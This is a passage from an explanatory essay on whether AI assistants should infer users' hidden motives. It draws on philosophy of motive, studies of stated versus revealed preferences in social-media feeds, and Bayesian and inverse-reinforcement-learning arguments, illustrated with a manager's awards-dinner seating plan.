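# Should AI assistants infer and act on motives their users do not state or could not admit?

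## What an undisclosed motive is

People who ask for help usually say what they want done but not why. A friend or a good secretary can often infer the reason from what they know about the person. Many AI assistants can now make similar guesses, because they can read a user's email, calendar and files and keep notes between conversations. They can guess at a range of motives, including ones the user would be embarrassed to admit, such as wanting higher status or wanting to get even with someone. Psychologists, moral philosophers and recommender-system researchers, among others, have studied parts of the question of whether assistants should infer and act on such motives.

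Suppose a manager named Mara asks her AI assistant to draw up the guest list and seating plan for her company's awards dinner. Her request mentions only the dinner, but her messages over the past few months suggest that she wants to be seen sitting beside the chief executive and to keep out a colleague who took credit for her work.

### Motives, intentions and other neighbours

A motive is the reason a person acts, either what they want from the action or what they are responding to. Mara's instruction is the sentence she typed. Her preferences are how she ranks her options, such as round tables over long ones. What people choose often differs from what they say they want. A need is something she would be worse off without, whether or not she has thought of it, such as a list of the guests' allergies. A personality trait is a lasting tendency. Mara may be competitive and still have no competitive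 motive for planning this dinner.

Intention is harder to separate from motive, and criminal lawyers have long argued over the line between them. One intention can serve very different motives. *The Unity of Motive* (Güver, 2024) discusses the English case of Inglis, in which a mother injected her comatose son with a lethal dose of heroin to end what she took to be his suffering. The court convicted her of murder because she had meant to kill him. In the court's view, her compassion was as irrelevant to that intention as a wish to be rid of her least favourite child would have been.

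Güver's own proposal is that a motive is a "focal desire", the outermost desire that steers the action and whose satisfaction would complete it. This definition gives us a place to stop asking "why?". Mara wants the seat so that people see her there, perhaps because that would help her get a promotion, which she may want for the security, and so on up to happiness. Nearly everyone's chain ends in happiness, but happiness guides very little of what they do at a dinner. On Güver's account, Mara's motive is the furthest desire that still steers her action, which could be visibility or the promotion, and each would call for different help.

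Desires can also conflict in a way that intentions cannot. Güver points out that a dieter can want a burger and want not to have one, but cannot intend both, because an intention settles what the person will do. So evidence that someone has a motive is not by itself evidence that they plan to act on it. Mara can want her colleague out of the room, tell a friend so, and still intend to invite him. She very probably also wants the evening to go well. The philosopher Henry Sidgwick, whom Güver quotes, thought complexity of motive "the rule rather than the exception".

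### Looking back and looking forward

The definition includes what a person "is responding to" because some motives are not goals. In *Intention*, Anscombe (1957) gave the example of revenge: "I killed him because he killed my brother." She called such motives backward-looking because they concern something that has already happened. Gratitude is another, as when someone brings flowers to the neighbour who looked after the dog. Other answers to "why?" give a result the person hopes for. Anscombe also described a third kind, which she called motive-in-general, or interpretative motive, with friendship as the example. Saying that someone acted "out of friendship" interprets the act without naming a past or future event.

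Not every past event that explains an action counts as a motive. According to *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004), a backward-looking motive depends on the person's idea of the past event as good or bad. Someone who avenges a killing, for example, thinks of the killing as a harm. A woman who shrieks at a face in the window has no such thought about the face, so fear is not her motive, and Anscombe would call the face a mental cause.

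Mara has a forward-looking motive, status-seeking, and a backward-looking one, her grudge, and different facts would undo them. Anscombe held that nobody can do one thing in order to bring about another while accepting that the other will not happen. If Mara learns that the chief executive will be abroad that week, she no longer has that reason to want the seat. Her grudge depends on whether the colleague did what she thinks he did, not on any result, and she would lose her reason for it if it turned out that her own boss had put the colleague's name on the work by mistake. The assistant could also find her other routes to visibility, such as presenting one of the awards, but a grudge has no obvious substitute. Güver holds that any emotion that can serve as a motive traces back to a desire, which would blur this contrast by making the grudge a wish to see the colleague miss out. That may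 be right, but the wish makes no sense without the injury behind it, and an assistant would have to understand that injury correctly.

### Three ways a motive stays hidden

An *unstated motive* is one the user has not mentioned but would readily confirm if asked. For example, a man asks for a quiet restaurant without adding that his father is hard of hearing, because it didn't seem worth typing. In borderline cases, whether the user would confirm the motive depends on who can see the conversation. A woman who wants early trains to another city for a job interview would tell an assistant on her own phone about the interview, but would deny it if her current employer could read the conversation.

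An *undisclosable motive* is one the user knows of but would deny or hide because admitting it would hurt them socially. For example, someone might ask for help writing a "concerned" note to his boss about a teammate's errors when he knows he wants the teammate to lose the project. Such a motive need not be bad. Wanting to look good in front of an ex is harmless, but many people would deny it. Some of this concealment may deserve protection because it lets people accept help they could not comfortably ask for. It is hard to classify someone who has given a more respectable reason so often that he half believes it.

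An *unrecognised motive* drives the user's behaviour without the user being aware of it. For example, a manager who feels threatened by a junior colleague might keep finding fault with her drafts, and be sincerely surprised to hear the reason. Such cases are a problem for Anscombe's theory, which ties intentional action to knowing, without self-observation, why one is acting. Speaks objects that self-deceived people act intentionally while holding false beliefs about their reasons, and sees no way around the problem. Güver suggests that an unconscious motive is whatever desire the person would name if fully reflective. This explains what it means to attribute such a motive to the manager, but nobody can ask him what he would say if he were fully reflective.

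Some influences that people do not recognise are not motives. A shopper may pick the item at the right-hand end of a table because of its position, without knowing that the position mattered. She does not want anything from the position, and she is not acting out of gratitude or revenge towards it. The position is a cause of her choice, but an assistant would be wrong to report it as her "real motive".

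Asking does not always separate the kinds. Someone hiding a motive and someone unaware of it will both answer "no", one of them honestly.

### How much people hide, and from whom

The most direct evidence on concealment comes from *Status Is a Four-Letter Word* (Kim and Pettit, 2015), which reports six studies in which participants consistently said they strive for status less than other people do. That cannot be true of people in general. The gap narrowed among participants who cared less about impression management (controlling how one comes across) and among those whose ability to do it was impaired. Kim and Pettit conclude that people actively conceal status striving, a stigmatised behaviour. The pattern fits that conclusion, because there is no obvious reason for an honest mistake about oneself to shrink when people care less about looking good. But the gap narrowed only partly, and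 the rest could be sincere error about one's own striving or other people's.

People have a practical reason to hide a desire for status. A Forbes article on the research, excerpted in NYU Stern's *Prof. Nathan Pettit discusses his research on status-seeking*, notes that most people dislike those who openly crave status, so seeking it blatantly is self-defeating. If Mara told the guests why she was sitting there, the seat would do less for her status.

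Psychologists dispute Kim and Pettit's view that status-striving is a basic human drive. Anderson, Hildreth and Howland (2015), in *Is the Desire for Status a Fundamental Human Motive?*, define status as the respect, admiration and voluntary deference that others give a person. They separate it from power, which people defer to because they have to, and from belonging, which means being liked and accepted. Several well-known lists of basic motives leave status out. Some theorists suspect that the desire for status merely derives from the need to belong, and some studies link a strong desire for it to poor adjustment. Sceptics can also point out that money, power and good looks predict well-being only weakly.

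Anderson and colleagues answer that last point by saying that none of those things is status. For example, a supervisor who got the job through a relative can have power but no respect. In the literature they reviewed, well-being, self-esteem and health appear to depend on the respect a person receives, and people across cultures, ages and personalities monitor their standing and react strongly to threats to it. Later writers have tended to agree with them. *Self-Esteem as a Hierometer* (2021) assumes that status-striving is universal, while Markus and Ridgeway, in *The Significance of Status* (2022), call status a powerful motive but stress that a shared cultural schema governs who receives it. The review makes a good case that the desire is widespread, which makes it reasonable for an assistant to suspect a status motive but is not evidence that Mara has one on this occasion.

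*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) is the classic source on influences that people do not recognise. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair over the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and virtually everyone denied its influence when asked directly. In another study, students who had memorised the word pair "ocean-moon" became more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent, and explained that it was the best-known brand or that their mother used it. Across eight such cues, the rate of target answers doubled from 10% to 20%. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their choices by applying a general theory about what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than by looking inward, and that they are right when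 the theory happens to fit.

Their evidence has weaknesses, some of which they listed themselves. A few participants may have denied the position effect to avoid looking silly, so the stocking study may have measured some concealment as well as ignorance. Adair and Spinner (1981), in *Subjects' access to cognitive processes*, called the review of earlier research selective and argued that participants' sense of what the experimenters wanted could have shaped the results. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have tested introspection on the wrong thing, because introspection is supposed to give access to the process of deciding, whereas the position of the stockings was a cause acting on that process. Choice-blindness experiments are harder to explain away. *People confabulate with high confidence* (2021) describes how participants pick the more attractive of two faces,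 and on some trials the experimenters then present the rejected face as the one they chose. Participants go on to explain why they preferred it.

Newer work has found ordinary self-knowledge to be more accurate. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had people make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes, and then say how much weight they had given each attribute. The average correlation between those answers and the weights that best explained the actual choices was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. Decision scientists surveyed by the team had predicted less accuracy. Other participants, who saw all of a person's choices and earned money for interpreting them correctly, described that person's reasons less accurately than the person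 did.

An assistant most resembles those observers, since it also works from a record of someone else's choices. The person who made the choices knew more than the observers did. But few people would be embarrassed to admit that the kitchen mattered more to them than the traffic, so the result is good evidence that asking works for motives people simply haven't stated and weak evidence about motives like grudges, which are harder to admit.

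Kevin Simler and Robin Hanson's book *The Elephant in the Brain* makes a much larger claim, that hidden motives account for a good part of schooling, medicine, charity and politics. Hanson, an economist, explains the method in Wiblin and Harris's interview *Why we have to lie to ourselves* (2018). He and Simler take the usual story about some area of life, collect facts it explains badly, and look for a motive that explains them better. For example, a desire to learn does not easily explain why the final year of college raises pay about three times as much as other years do, although students learn no more in it, or why nobody minded Hanson sitting in on Stanford classes for free. Both facts make more sense if students attend largely to show how clever, conscientious and conformist they are.

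Hanson argues that people hide their motives because many social rules concern motives. It is forgivable to hit someone by accident but not on purpose, for example, so people need a presentable account of why they act. He compares the conscious mind to a press secretary who supplies one. He thinks how far people believe their own account depends on the topic and the company. Someone may admit in a bar what they would never put in an application letter. His thesis therefore covers both motives people cannot disclose and motives they do not recognise, and one person can move between the two within a day.

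The main objection is that a hidden-motive story can be fitted to almost any behaviour. Someone can explain a public donation as a bid for admiration, and an anonymous one as a way to feel superior or a hope that word will get out, so nothing the donor does could count against the theory. Hanson grants that almost every possible motive shows up in almost every area of life, and that the official motive is usually real, only smaller than people like to admit. This makes his thesis easier to believe but harder to refute, because the argument is now about proportions. His defence has to rest on puzzles, the patterns that a hidden motive explains and the official one does not. That is a fair test for a school system with millions of graduates, but one woman planning one dinner provides far less evidence. If she seats herself beside the chief executive, the reason could also be that she has to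 cue the speeches.

### Four questions about Mara's dinner

Whether the assistant should infer and act on Mara's motives breaks down into four questions. The first is whether it may infer the motive. An inference here is a conclusion about the user that goes beyond what she said or the system directly recorded, so "Mara resents him" is an inference even if it is based entirely on her own messages. The second is whether the assistant may keep the inference in its user model, the set of facts and inferences about her that the system uses to shape its help. If kept, the inference could affect a performance review she asks it to draft next spring. The third is whether the assistant may act on the inference, by putting her at the top table or leaving the colleague off the list. The fourth is whether it may mention the inference to her.

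Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the others, and the answers may well differ between the seat and the grudge. The assistant could seat Mara beside the chief executive without saying why. It could ask her whether everyone on her team, including the colleague, should be on the list, and keep no record of what prompted the question.

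## Why requests and past choices mislead an assistant

Mara's assistant can use her request and her past choices to work out what she wants. The argument for inferring motives starts from the weaknesses of both. Requests are incomplete, so an assistant that follows them literally will often miss the point. Past choices could fill the gaps, but they reflect impulse and habit as well as what the person wants. If both premises are true, the assistant also needs a theory of why the person is acting in order to help well.

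Most of the evidence comes from recommender systems, the software that picks which posts, films or products to show someone. Their designers have spent years trying to infer what people want from their clicks, and researchers have measured how far the results differ from what those people say they want.

### What a request leaves out

Few people would dispute the first premise. Mara did not mention the guests' allergies or which two directors are not on speaking terms, but a seating plan that ignored either would annoy her.

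*Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) describes the same problem, which it calls the "articulation gap", among people who write instructions for their own social media feeds. The researchers had a language model interview users about the feed they wanted and raise refinements and edge cases they might not have considered. Users preferred the resulting feed 48% of the time, disfavoured it 29% of the time, and were otherwise neutral. They liked it most when their first description had left out their more specific or unusual preferences.

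The interview questions helped without anyone guessing at motives. Asking works for unstated motives, but Mara is unlikely to tell an interviewer, human or software, that she wants a colleague kept out of the room. The assistant would have little evidence of her grudge except what she has said and done elsewhere.

### What past choices get wrong

A person's revealed preference is what their choices suggest they want, and their stated preference is what they say they want. In *Human bias in algorithm design*, Morewedge, Mullainathan and colleagues trace economists' distrust of any measure except observed behaviour back to Pareto. Choices have an advantage over words because they can reveal a want that the person didn't know they had.

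Choices depend partly on circumstances that have little to do with what a person wants. People save more for retirement when the money comes out of future raises than when it reduces their present pay. As Morewedge and colleagues point out, an algorithm would infer that people like to save a lot if it were trained on the first arrangement, and the opposite if it were trained on the second. Habits can also mislead, since most smokers want to quit. Netflix users tend to fill their watch lists with highbrow films but stream the lowbrow ones the site recommends.

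Sometimes a system learns from choices it helped shape. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes a seven-week experiment on X that randomly assigned active users to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one. The algorithmic feed favoured conservative content and political activists. Users who saw it began following conservative activist accounts and kept following them after switching feeds. Software that inferred those users' politics from the accounts they follow would partly be measuring the effect of the feed's recommendations.

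An assistant can make this mistake without inferring any motive. Suppose Mara left her colleague off two meeting invitations in the week she found out about the stolen credit. If the assistant built the dinner list from her recent invitations, it would leave him out again. It would be acting on her grudge without considering whether she has one or still wants to act on it.

### The inversion problem

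*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2023) describes the general form of this difficulty. Designers often want to know something about a person's mind, such as what she likes, but their data cover only what she does. They have to infer the mental state from the behaviour, which is the inversion problem. Someone who only needs to predict the behaviour does not face it.

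Their main example is an imaginary smart pantry that tracks what its owner eats and reorders accordingly. It never runs out of milk, and it sends samples of new foods that the owner turns out to like. But he cannot resist Doritos, and before the pantry arrived he had limited himself to keeping a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that the bags empty quickly, so it orders larger bags, then more of them. It predicts what he will eat very accurately, yet he ends up eating far more Doritos than he wants to. Kleinberg and Mullainathan specify that the manufacturer's only goal is a pantry its customers will enjoy in the long term, so greed does not explain the failure.

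The second example is a submarine commander using sonar, who has no windows, only a list of how long sound waves took to return. Converting those times into distances requires physics, because the speed of sound in water depends on temperature, pressure and salinity. More measurements would not help a commander who didn't know the physics. Kleinberg and Mullainathan think behavioural data also need a theory to interpret them, but that the need is easier to miss because it is natural to read a click as a sign of liking.

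A formula from Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Automaticity*, helps to show why more data of the same kind will not solve the problem. Ludwig and Mullainathan are among the authors of this paper too. In a slightly simplified form, the chance that a user clicks on a post rises with

u × (1 − b × g)

where u is how much the user values the post, g is 1 if the post comes from someone outside the user's own social group and 0 if not, and b is the strength of a snap bias against outsiders. The bias is larger when people choose quickly. Now take two posts by outsiders. One is worth 2 to a user whose bias is 0.5, and the other is worth 1 to a user with no bias. The formula gives 1 in both cases, so the two posts attract clicks at the same rate. A system with unlimited click data would learn that rate perfectly and still could not tell a post the user doesn't much want from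 a post she wants and skips by reflex.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan suggest partial remedies. A platform can compare behaviours that take different amounts of thought, such as clicking on an article and reading it to the end, and treat a large difference between them as a warning. It can survey a few people and apply what it learns to similar users. The pantry could keep ordering fruit and vegetables while treating the Doritos as open to several explanations, which they liken to a "psychological uncertainty interval". None of these fully reveals what the person wants, because a behaviour that is less prone to bias can still be biased, and someone has to assume how the bias shrinks as people think harder.

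One of their success stories weakens the argument for inferring personal motives. People tend to click on search results near the top of the page even when better ones are lower down. Researchers measured this with eye-tracking, and engineers used the finding to improve search rankings. The correction requires a theory of how people read a page of results, but no view about why a particular person is searching. The inversion problem shows that a system needs some account of how behaviour relates to wants, but that account can sometimes be a general fact about people, with no guess about anyone's secrets.

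### How far feeds depart from what users say

Agan and colleagues looked for the effect on Facebook. They had 662 American users share their screens on video calls while interviewers recorded the first 60 posts in each user's News Feed. Users rated each post by a person from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely wanted to see), and the interviewers noted each poster's apparent race. Users' ratings did not favor posts by people of their own race, but among posts they wanted equally, the feed placed those posts 1.19 places higher on average.

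The team also examined People You May Know, Facebook's list of suggested friends, for 436 users. They detected no bias there and could rule out one larger than about a fifth of a place in the ranking. They think this is because people scroll through posts by reflex but think before adding a friend, which matches what 300 other users told them in a survey. An audit of 200 users in India, which looked at religion instead of race, found a similar pattern. The feed ranked posts from the user's own religious group 1.11 places higher, and the friend suggestions again showed no clear bias, although the smaller sample made that result less precise.

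In one group of 104 American Facebook users, people of the user's own race had written 44.7% of the ten posts users most wanted to see, 50.5% of the first ten Facebook showed them, and 59.9% of the ten they had most recently reacted to or commented on. The feed's share of same-race posts therefore fell between the share users said they wanted and the share they engaged with.

Facebook's two algorithms differ in many ways besides how carefully people use them, so Agan and colleagues also ran laboratory experiments. In the first, 981 people chose films from recommendations that carried randomly assigned names. Those in a hurry favoured recommenders from their own group by 3.1 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for those who were not rushed. A second experiment, with 753 white men, found no statistically significant favouritism in either condition, although an algorithm trained on the rushed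 choices was again more biased than one trained on the unhurried choices. The evidence that the feed differs from users' stated wishes is therefore stronger than the evidence that haste explains the difference.

On Twitter the size of the gap depended on the subject. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 users: the first ten that the platform's ranking would have shown them and the ten most recent from accounts they followed. The platform ranked tweets by predicted engagement, such as replying, retweeting or lingering. Participants then said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one. Overall they liked the platform's selection very slightly better, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they liked its political tweets less than the chronological ones,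 by 0.18 standard deviations, and those it selected expressed much more anger. Twitter's internal experiments had found that the same ranking made people spend more time on the site.

For *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026), Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues surveyed 715 American users of X on 19 basic values and compared each user's answers with the posts in their feeds. The accounts that people chose to follow tended to reflect their values, while the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that clashed with them. Replies were largely responsible, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). They made up only 6.8% of interactions, but people often replied to posts they objected to, and the algorithm appeared to give replies extra weight.

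On X, replies were a worse guide than likes to what people want, which complicates one of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's remedies. They suggest that commenting may be a better guide than clicking because it may take more deliberation. Writing a reply does take more effort than pressing "like", but people can use a reply to tell a stranger he is wrong, and that is not a request to see more posts from people like him.

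X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave a similar account in a public response reported by 404 Media. He said that people who replied angrily to posts had been shown more posts like them, and that the company had since given predicted replies fifteen times as much weight when the post came from a friend. By his account, this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The change amounts to a crude theory of motive, that people reply to friends because they like them and to strangers because they are angry. The theory is often wrong about individuals, but using it seems to have worked better than ignoring motive altogether.

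### Feeds that follow stated wishes

If behaviour is a poor guide, a system could instead rely on what people say they want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* (2023) reports an early test. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues asked 898 people how much they actually wanted to read various news articles and how much they would ideally want to. They used the answers to train two recommenders, which they tried on 6,488 new participants. The "ideal" recommender was more likely to suggest personal finance tips, for example, while the "actual" one was more likely to suggest a story about a paternity scandal.

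Where the two systems recommended different articles, 52% of people chose to read the one matched to their actual preferences and 40% the one matched to their ideals. The first group also enjoyed the reading more. But people given the ideal article felt better off afterwards, scoring 3.91 against 3.20 on a seven-point scale, and said they would pay about a fifth more for the service. The higher score doesn't settle whether they were better off, because it is self-reported. Someone who thinks he ought to read about pensions may also think he ought to feel better off afterwards, and answer accordingly.

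Stated wishes can also favour one's own political side. When Milli and colleagues re-ranked each person's tweets by what that person had asked for, the selection became less angry and less partisan, but much of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side barely changed. The team had only about twenty tweets per person, roughly half of them picked for engagement, so a larger pool might have included more civil tweets from the other side. Still, the result differs from the Facebook audit, where own-group bias disappeared once people gave their considered wishes. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's political side may be partly deliberate.

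More recently, Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) re-ranked people's own X feeds by the values those people said mattered to them, in two studies of 141 and 250 users reported in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. The new order was almost unrelated to the platform's, with an average correlation of 0.06, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Users could pick out the re-ranked feed 72.6% of the time when it followed a single value and 61.5% of the time when it followed several. But being able to recognise the feed doesn't mean they would be glad of it after a month.

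Longer trials in ordinary use are more informative, but the ones so far are small. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a browser extension for YouTube Shorts with 15 people over ten days. When a user seemed to regret a run of videos, such as game clips, the extension offered to show fewer of them. People with the extension wanted to see 49.3% of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20.3% for those who had to take the initiative themselves. The first group also revised their stated preferences an average of 11.5 times each, while the second group hardly ever did. A preference someone stated months ago may be as out of date as an old click.

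The largest recent field test, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), altered the Facebook, Reddit and X feeds of 9,386 people over six months, using rankings that researchers had designed to reduce political hostility rather than to follow users' stated wishes. Polarisation fell by about 0.03 standard deviations, but well-being did not change, and users reported more negative experiences on the platforms. In this case, replacing clicks with the researchers' idea of what is good for people did not make users feel better served.

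### Three readings of the gap

In all of these studies, people choose one thing and ask for another. The request might reflect what the person really wants, and the choice might be a lapse of self-control, as in the story of the Doritos. But the choice might also serve a real motive that the person has covered with a respectable answer. Or the answer might be unreliable because the person said what the questioner seemed to want to hear.

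Suppose an architect named Owen spends half an hour most nights looking at posts by former classmates who have won prizes or opened their own firms. He often closes the app feeling envious. When the platform surveys him, he asks for fewer posts like these and more about building design.

If this is a lapse, Owen meant what he said in the survey. He gives in to the posts when he is tired and would be glad to have them gone, so the system should show him fewer.

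Alternatively, Owen may want to know how he is doing compared with his classmates, and would never write that on a form, since an architect is supposed to be interested in building design. If the platform removed his classmates' posts, it would take away his reason for opening the app, and he would probably look his classmates up one by one. A system designed to serve this motive would show him more of their posts, perhaps including those from classmates whose careers have been ordinary. Whether it should serve the motive depends partly on whether Owen would endorse it on reflection.

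Or he may have said yes because the survey asked whether he would like "more meaningful content", and hardly anyone would say no to that. In that case the system has nothing to uncover. He likes seeing what people he knows are up to, and he accepts the passing envy that comes with it. The platform should ignore the answer, leave his feed alone and ask again in more neutral words.

The same clicks and survey answer therefore support showing Owen fewer of these posts, more of them, or as many as before. A system that misinterpreted them could serve him worse than one that did what he asked without guessing at his motives.

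Some of the studies can rule out certain explanations. Agan and colleagues did not tell participants that the Facebook audit concerned race, and none of the 50 they asked about its purpose guessed it. To fake even-handed ratings, a participant would also have had to keep a running tally across dozens of posts. So participants were probably not giving the interviewer the answers they thought she wanted, even though she was watching their screens. The Netflix watch lists are harder to interpret because a person can fill a list with serious films to please himself, even when nobody has asked him for an answer.

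Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026), in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, tried to reduce the pressure to look good by having 20 young adults design a news feed for an invented person instead of for themselves. The participants built feeds of higher quality than one designed to maximise engagement, and found them more satisfying. They also blamed the algorithm for low-quality posts that they themselves engaged with. The exercise makes it easier to be frank, since participants don't have to admit anything about their own habits. But people may choose for a stranger what they think a sensible person should read, which is close to the respectable answer the method was meant to avoid.

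Taking something away can be more informative than asking about it. Morewedge and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. Afterwards the users spent 22% less time on the site than before and reported greater well-being, which suggests that part of their earlier use was habit. A platform could similarly hide his classmates' posts from Owen for a month. If he never noticed, that would be fairly strong evidence of a lapse. If he went looking for them, the platform couldn't tell from his searches whether he wanted to know how his classmates were getting on or just had a strong habit.

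## Whether behaviour can reveal a motive

Owen's browsing fits at least three explanations, but that does not make them equally likely. To compare them, an observer needs to know how plausible each one was beforehand and how well it predicts what Owen did. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability theory, combines the two:

P(motive | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | motive) × P(motive)

P(motive) is the prior, the probability the observer gives the motive before seeing the behaviour. P(behaviour | motive) is the likelihood, the chance that someone with that motive would behave this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the observer calculates the right-hand side for every candidate motive and then scales the results to add up to 100%.

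### Mara's guest list

Suppose that 10% of managers in Mara's position hold a grudge against a colleague. Managers with a grudge leave the colleague off a draft guest list 60% of the time, and managers without one do so 15% of the time, because they forget or run short of seats. These numbers are invented to show how the rule works.

Out of 1,000 such managers, 100 have a grudge, and 60 of those leave the colleague off. The other 900 have no grudge, but 135 of them also leave him off. So if Mara's draft omits her colleague, she is one of 195 managers, 60 of whom have a grudge, and the probability that she has one is about 31%. The omission has tripled the probability, but an innocent explanation is still more than twice as likely.

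Suppose she also leaves him off the invitation to drinks before the dinner, and that this omission is as likely as the first in each group. If the two omissions are independent within each group, so that one does not make the other more likely, then 36 of the 60 managers with a grudge will have made both, as will about 20 of the 135 without one. The probability of a grudge rises to 64%.

But Mara may have made the drinks list by copying the dinner list. In that case the second omission would have followed whether or not she had a grudge, and the probability stays at 31%. In an intermediate case, suppose managers who have already left a colleague off one list leave him off the next 90% of the time when they have a grudge and 60% of the time when they don't. The second omission then raises the probability to 40%.

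An assistant with access to months of email can mistake related cues for independent ones. Ten meetings without the colleague might all come from one calendar group that somebody set up before he joined. An assistant that treated them as ten independent cues would put the probability of a grudge above 99.99%.

The probability that she has a grudge also depends on the prior, which is the share of managers in her position who have one. If that share were 2%, the omission from the draft would raise the probability to about 8%. If it were 30%, the omission would raise it to 63%. The stolen credit is a good reason to use a higher prior than for a manager picked at random. Whether any of these figures is high enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

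### Where the likelihoods come from

To say how often someone with a grudge would leave a colleague off a list, an observer needs a theory of how people choose. The standard one assumes that people usually pick the option they value more, but not always, and that they make small mistakes more often than large ones. For two options, A and B, with values U(A) and U(B), it gives

P(choose A) = exp(U(A)/τ) / [exp(U(A)/τ) + exp(U(B)/τ)]

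The odds of choosing the better option rise exponentially with its advantage. The temperature, τ, measures how noisy the choices are. When τ is close to zero, the person almost always takes the better option, and when it is very large, she picks either option about equally often.

Economists call this formula the logit model, and computer scientists call it softmax. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trace how the two fields arrived at the same mathematics but interpreted the noise differently. Economists usually assume that people choose the best option every time, and that their choices look random only because the observer cannot see everything that matters to them. Under that assumption, Mara's "mistake" might be a sensible response to something the assistant doesn't know, such as her colleague having told her in the corridor that he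 would be on holiday.

The invented figures for Mara fit the formula. Suppose τ is 1 and, without a grudge, she values including the colleague on the list 1.73 units more than leaving him off. She then leaves him off 15% of the time. If a grudge makes her value leaving him off 0.41 units more than including him, this rises to 60%. But if she makes lists carelessly, so that τ is 5, the same values give 41% and 52%. Leaving him off is then nearly as common without a grudge as with one, so the omission raises the probability of a grudge only from 10% to 12%.

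What a person's choice reveals also depends on the alternatives she had. In *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships*, Chen, Thomas and colleagues (2026) studied how observers interpret everyday acts such as two people eating from one burrito. This suggests that the two are close, because mere acquaintances would find it uncomfortable, but it suggests much less if the food truck had only one burrito left. Their model assumes that an act takes physical effort and causes social discomfort, and that the discomfort shrinks as the relationship becomes more intimate. The model captured people's judgements in six experiments with 1,554 participants. By the same logic, leaving the colleague out of a room that holds two hundred reveals more about Mara than leaving him out of a room that holds twelve.

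Even with the alternatives fixed, several motives can lead to the same act. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) uses the dictator game, in which one player decides how much money each of two people receives. A player who splits a fixed sum equally may care about the other person or may dislike unequal outcomes. The split doesn't show which, because giving more of a fixed sum to the poorer player always narrows the gap. The two motives lead to different choices when the options are three coins each, or three for the chooser and five for the other person. Someone who cares only about the other's welfare takes the unequal option, and someone who only dislikes inequality takes the equal one.

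Stanley and colleagues therefore drew the payoffs at random, which allowed 625 different games, and had participants predict other players' choices over several rounds. A Bayesian model that updated its estimates of another player's motives after each choice matched these predictions better than the non-Bayesian alternatives. So people seem to infer motives in roughly this way, though their priors can be wrong. Before seeing any choices, participants expected others to mind being behind more than being ahead, but the players' choices showed the reverse.

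The team also compared 526 formulas for what people value, and warns that if a formula leaves out a motive, that motive's effects will look like the effects of something else. Without a term for kindness, for example, kind acts will look like a dislike of inequality. An assistant that considered only "grudge" and "forgot" as explanations would make the same error if Mara had left the colleague out because he had asked her not to invite him.

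### Different goals, identical behaviour

A well-chosen further observation could help in all these cases, but in others none can. Researchers study the problem most directly in inverse reinforcement learning, where a program works out a person's goals from a record of their actions. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps used 110 million trips to estimate how drivers trade off time, distance, hills and scenery, which improved its recommended routes by 16–24%. But the method needs an assumption about how well people pursue their goals, and drivers are usually trying to reach their destination.

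Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person as a goal and a "planner", which turns the goal into actions and contains all the person's reasoning flaws. Without an assumption about the planner, even an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation cannot recover the goal, because for any goal there is some planner that would produce exactly this behaviour.

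Three descriptions of Mara predict the same guest lists for the rest of her career. In the first, she wants the colleague kept out and chooses sensible ways to do it. In the second, she wants him there and reliably chooses the worst way to bring it about. In the third, she has no goal and writes her lists by reflex. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post on their result, points out that no data can change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. The likelihoods are equal, so the observer is left with the prior. The difference still matters to an assistant trying to give Mara what she wants, because it would keep him out under the first description and bring him in under the second.

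Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest of several theories that fit equally well, as scientists often do, doesn't work here. It doesn't rule out the perverse Mara, even though most people would dismiss her as absurdly contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce the description. Turning the sensible Mara into the perverse one only requires reversing both the goal and the planner, which takes a few extra symbols. The reflex description is probably shorter than either, because it includes only her behaviour and not her goals. A realistic description has to specify how strongly each bias affects her and when, which makes it long.

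That last step is less secure than the rest. Armstrong and Mindermann call it a conjecture and support it mostly with qualitative arguments, such as the long history of failed attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality. The result also assumes a "reasonable" programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right answer was the shortest. But the reversed pair alone makes simplicity useless as a guide to whether Mara wants her colleague in the room.

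The poker example is less strange. Alice has a very strong hand, which Bob can beat only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want the money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and believe, based on his confidence, that he has the winning cards. These goals are opposites, but each would lead her to call when combined with a reasonable belief about who will win.

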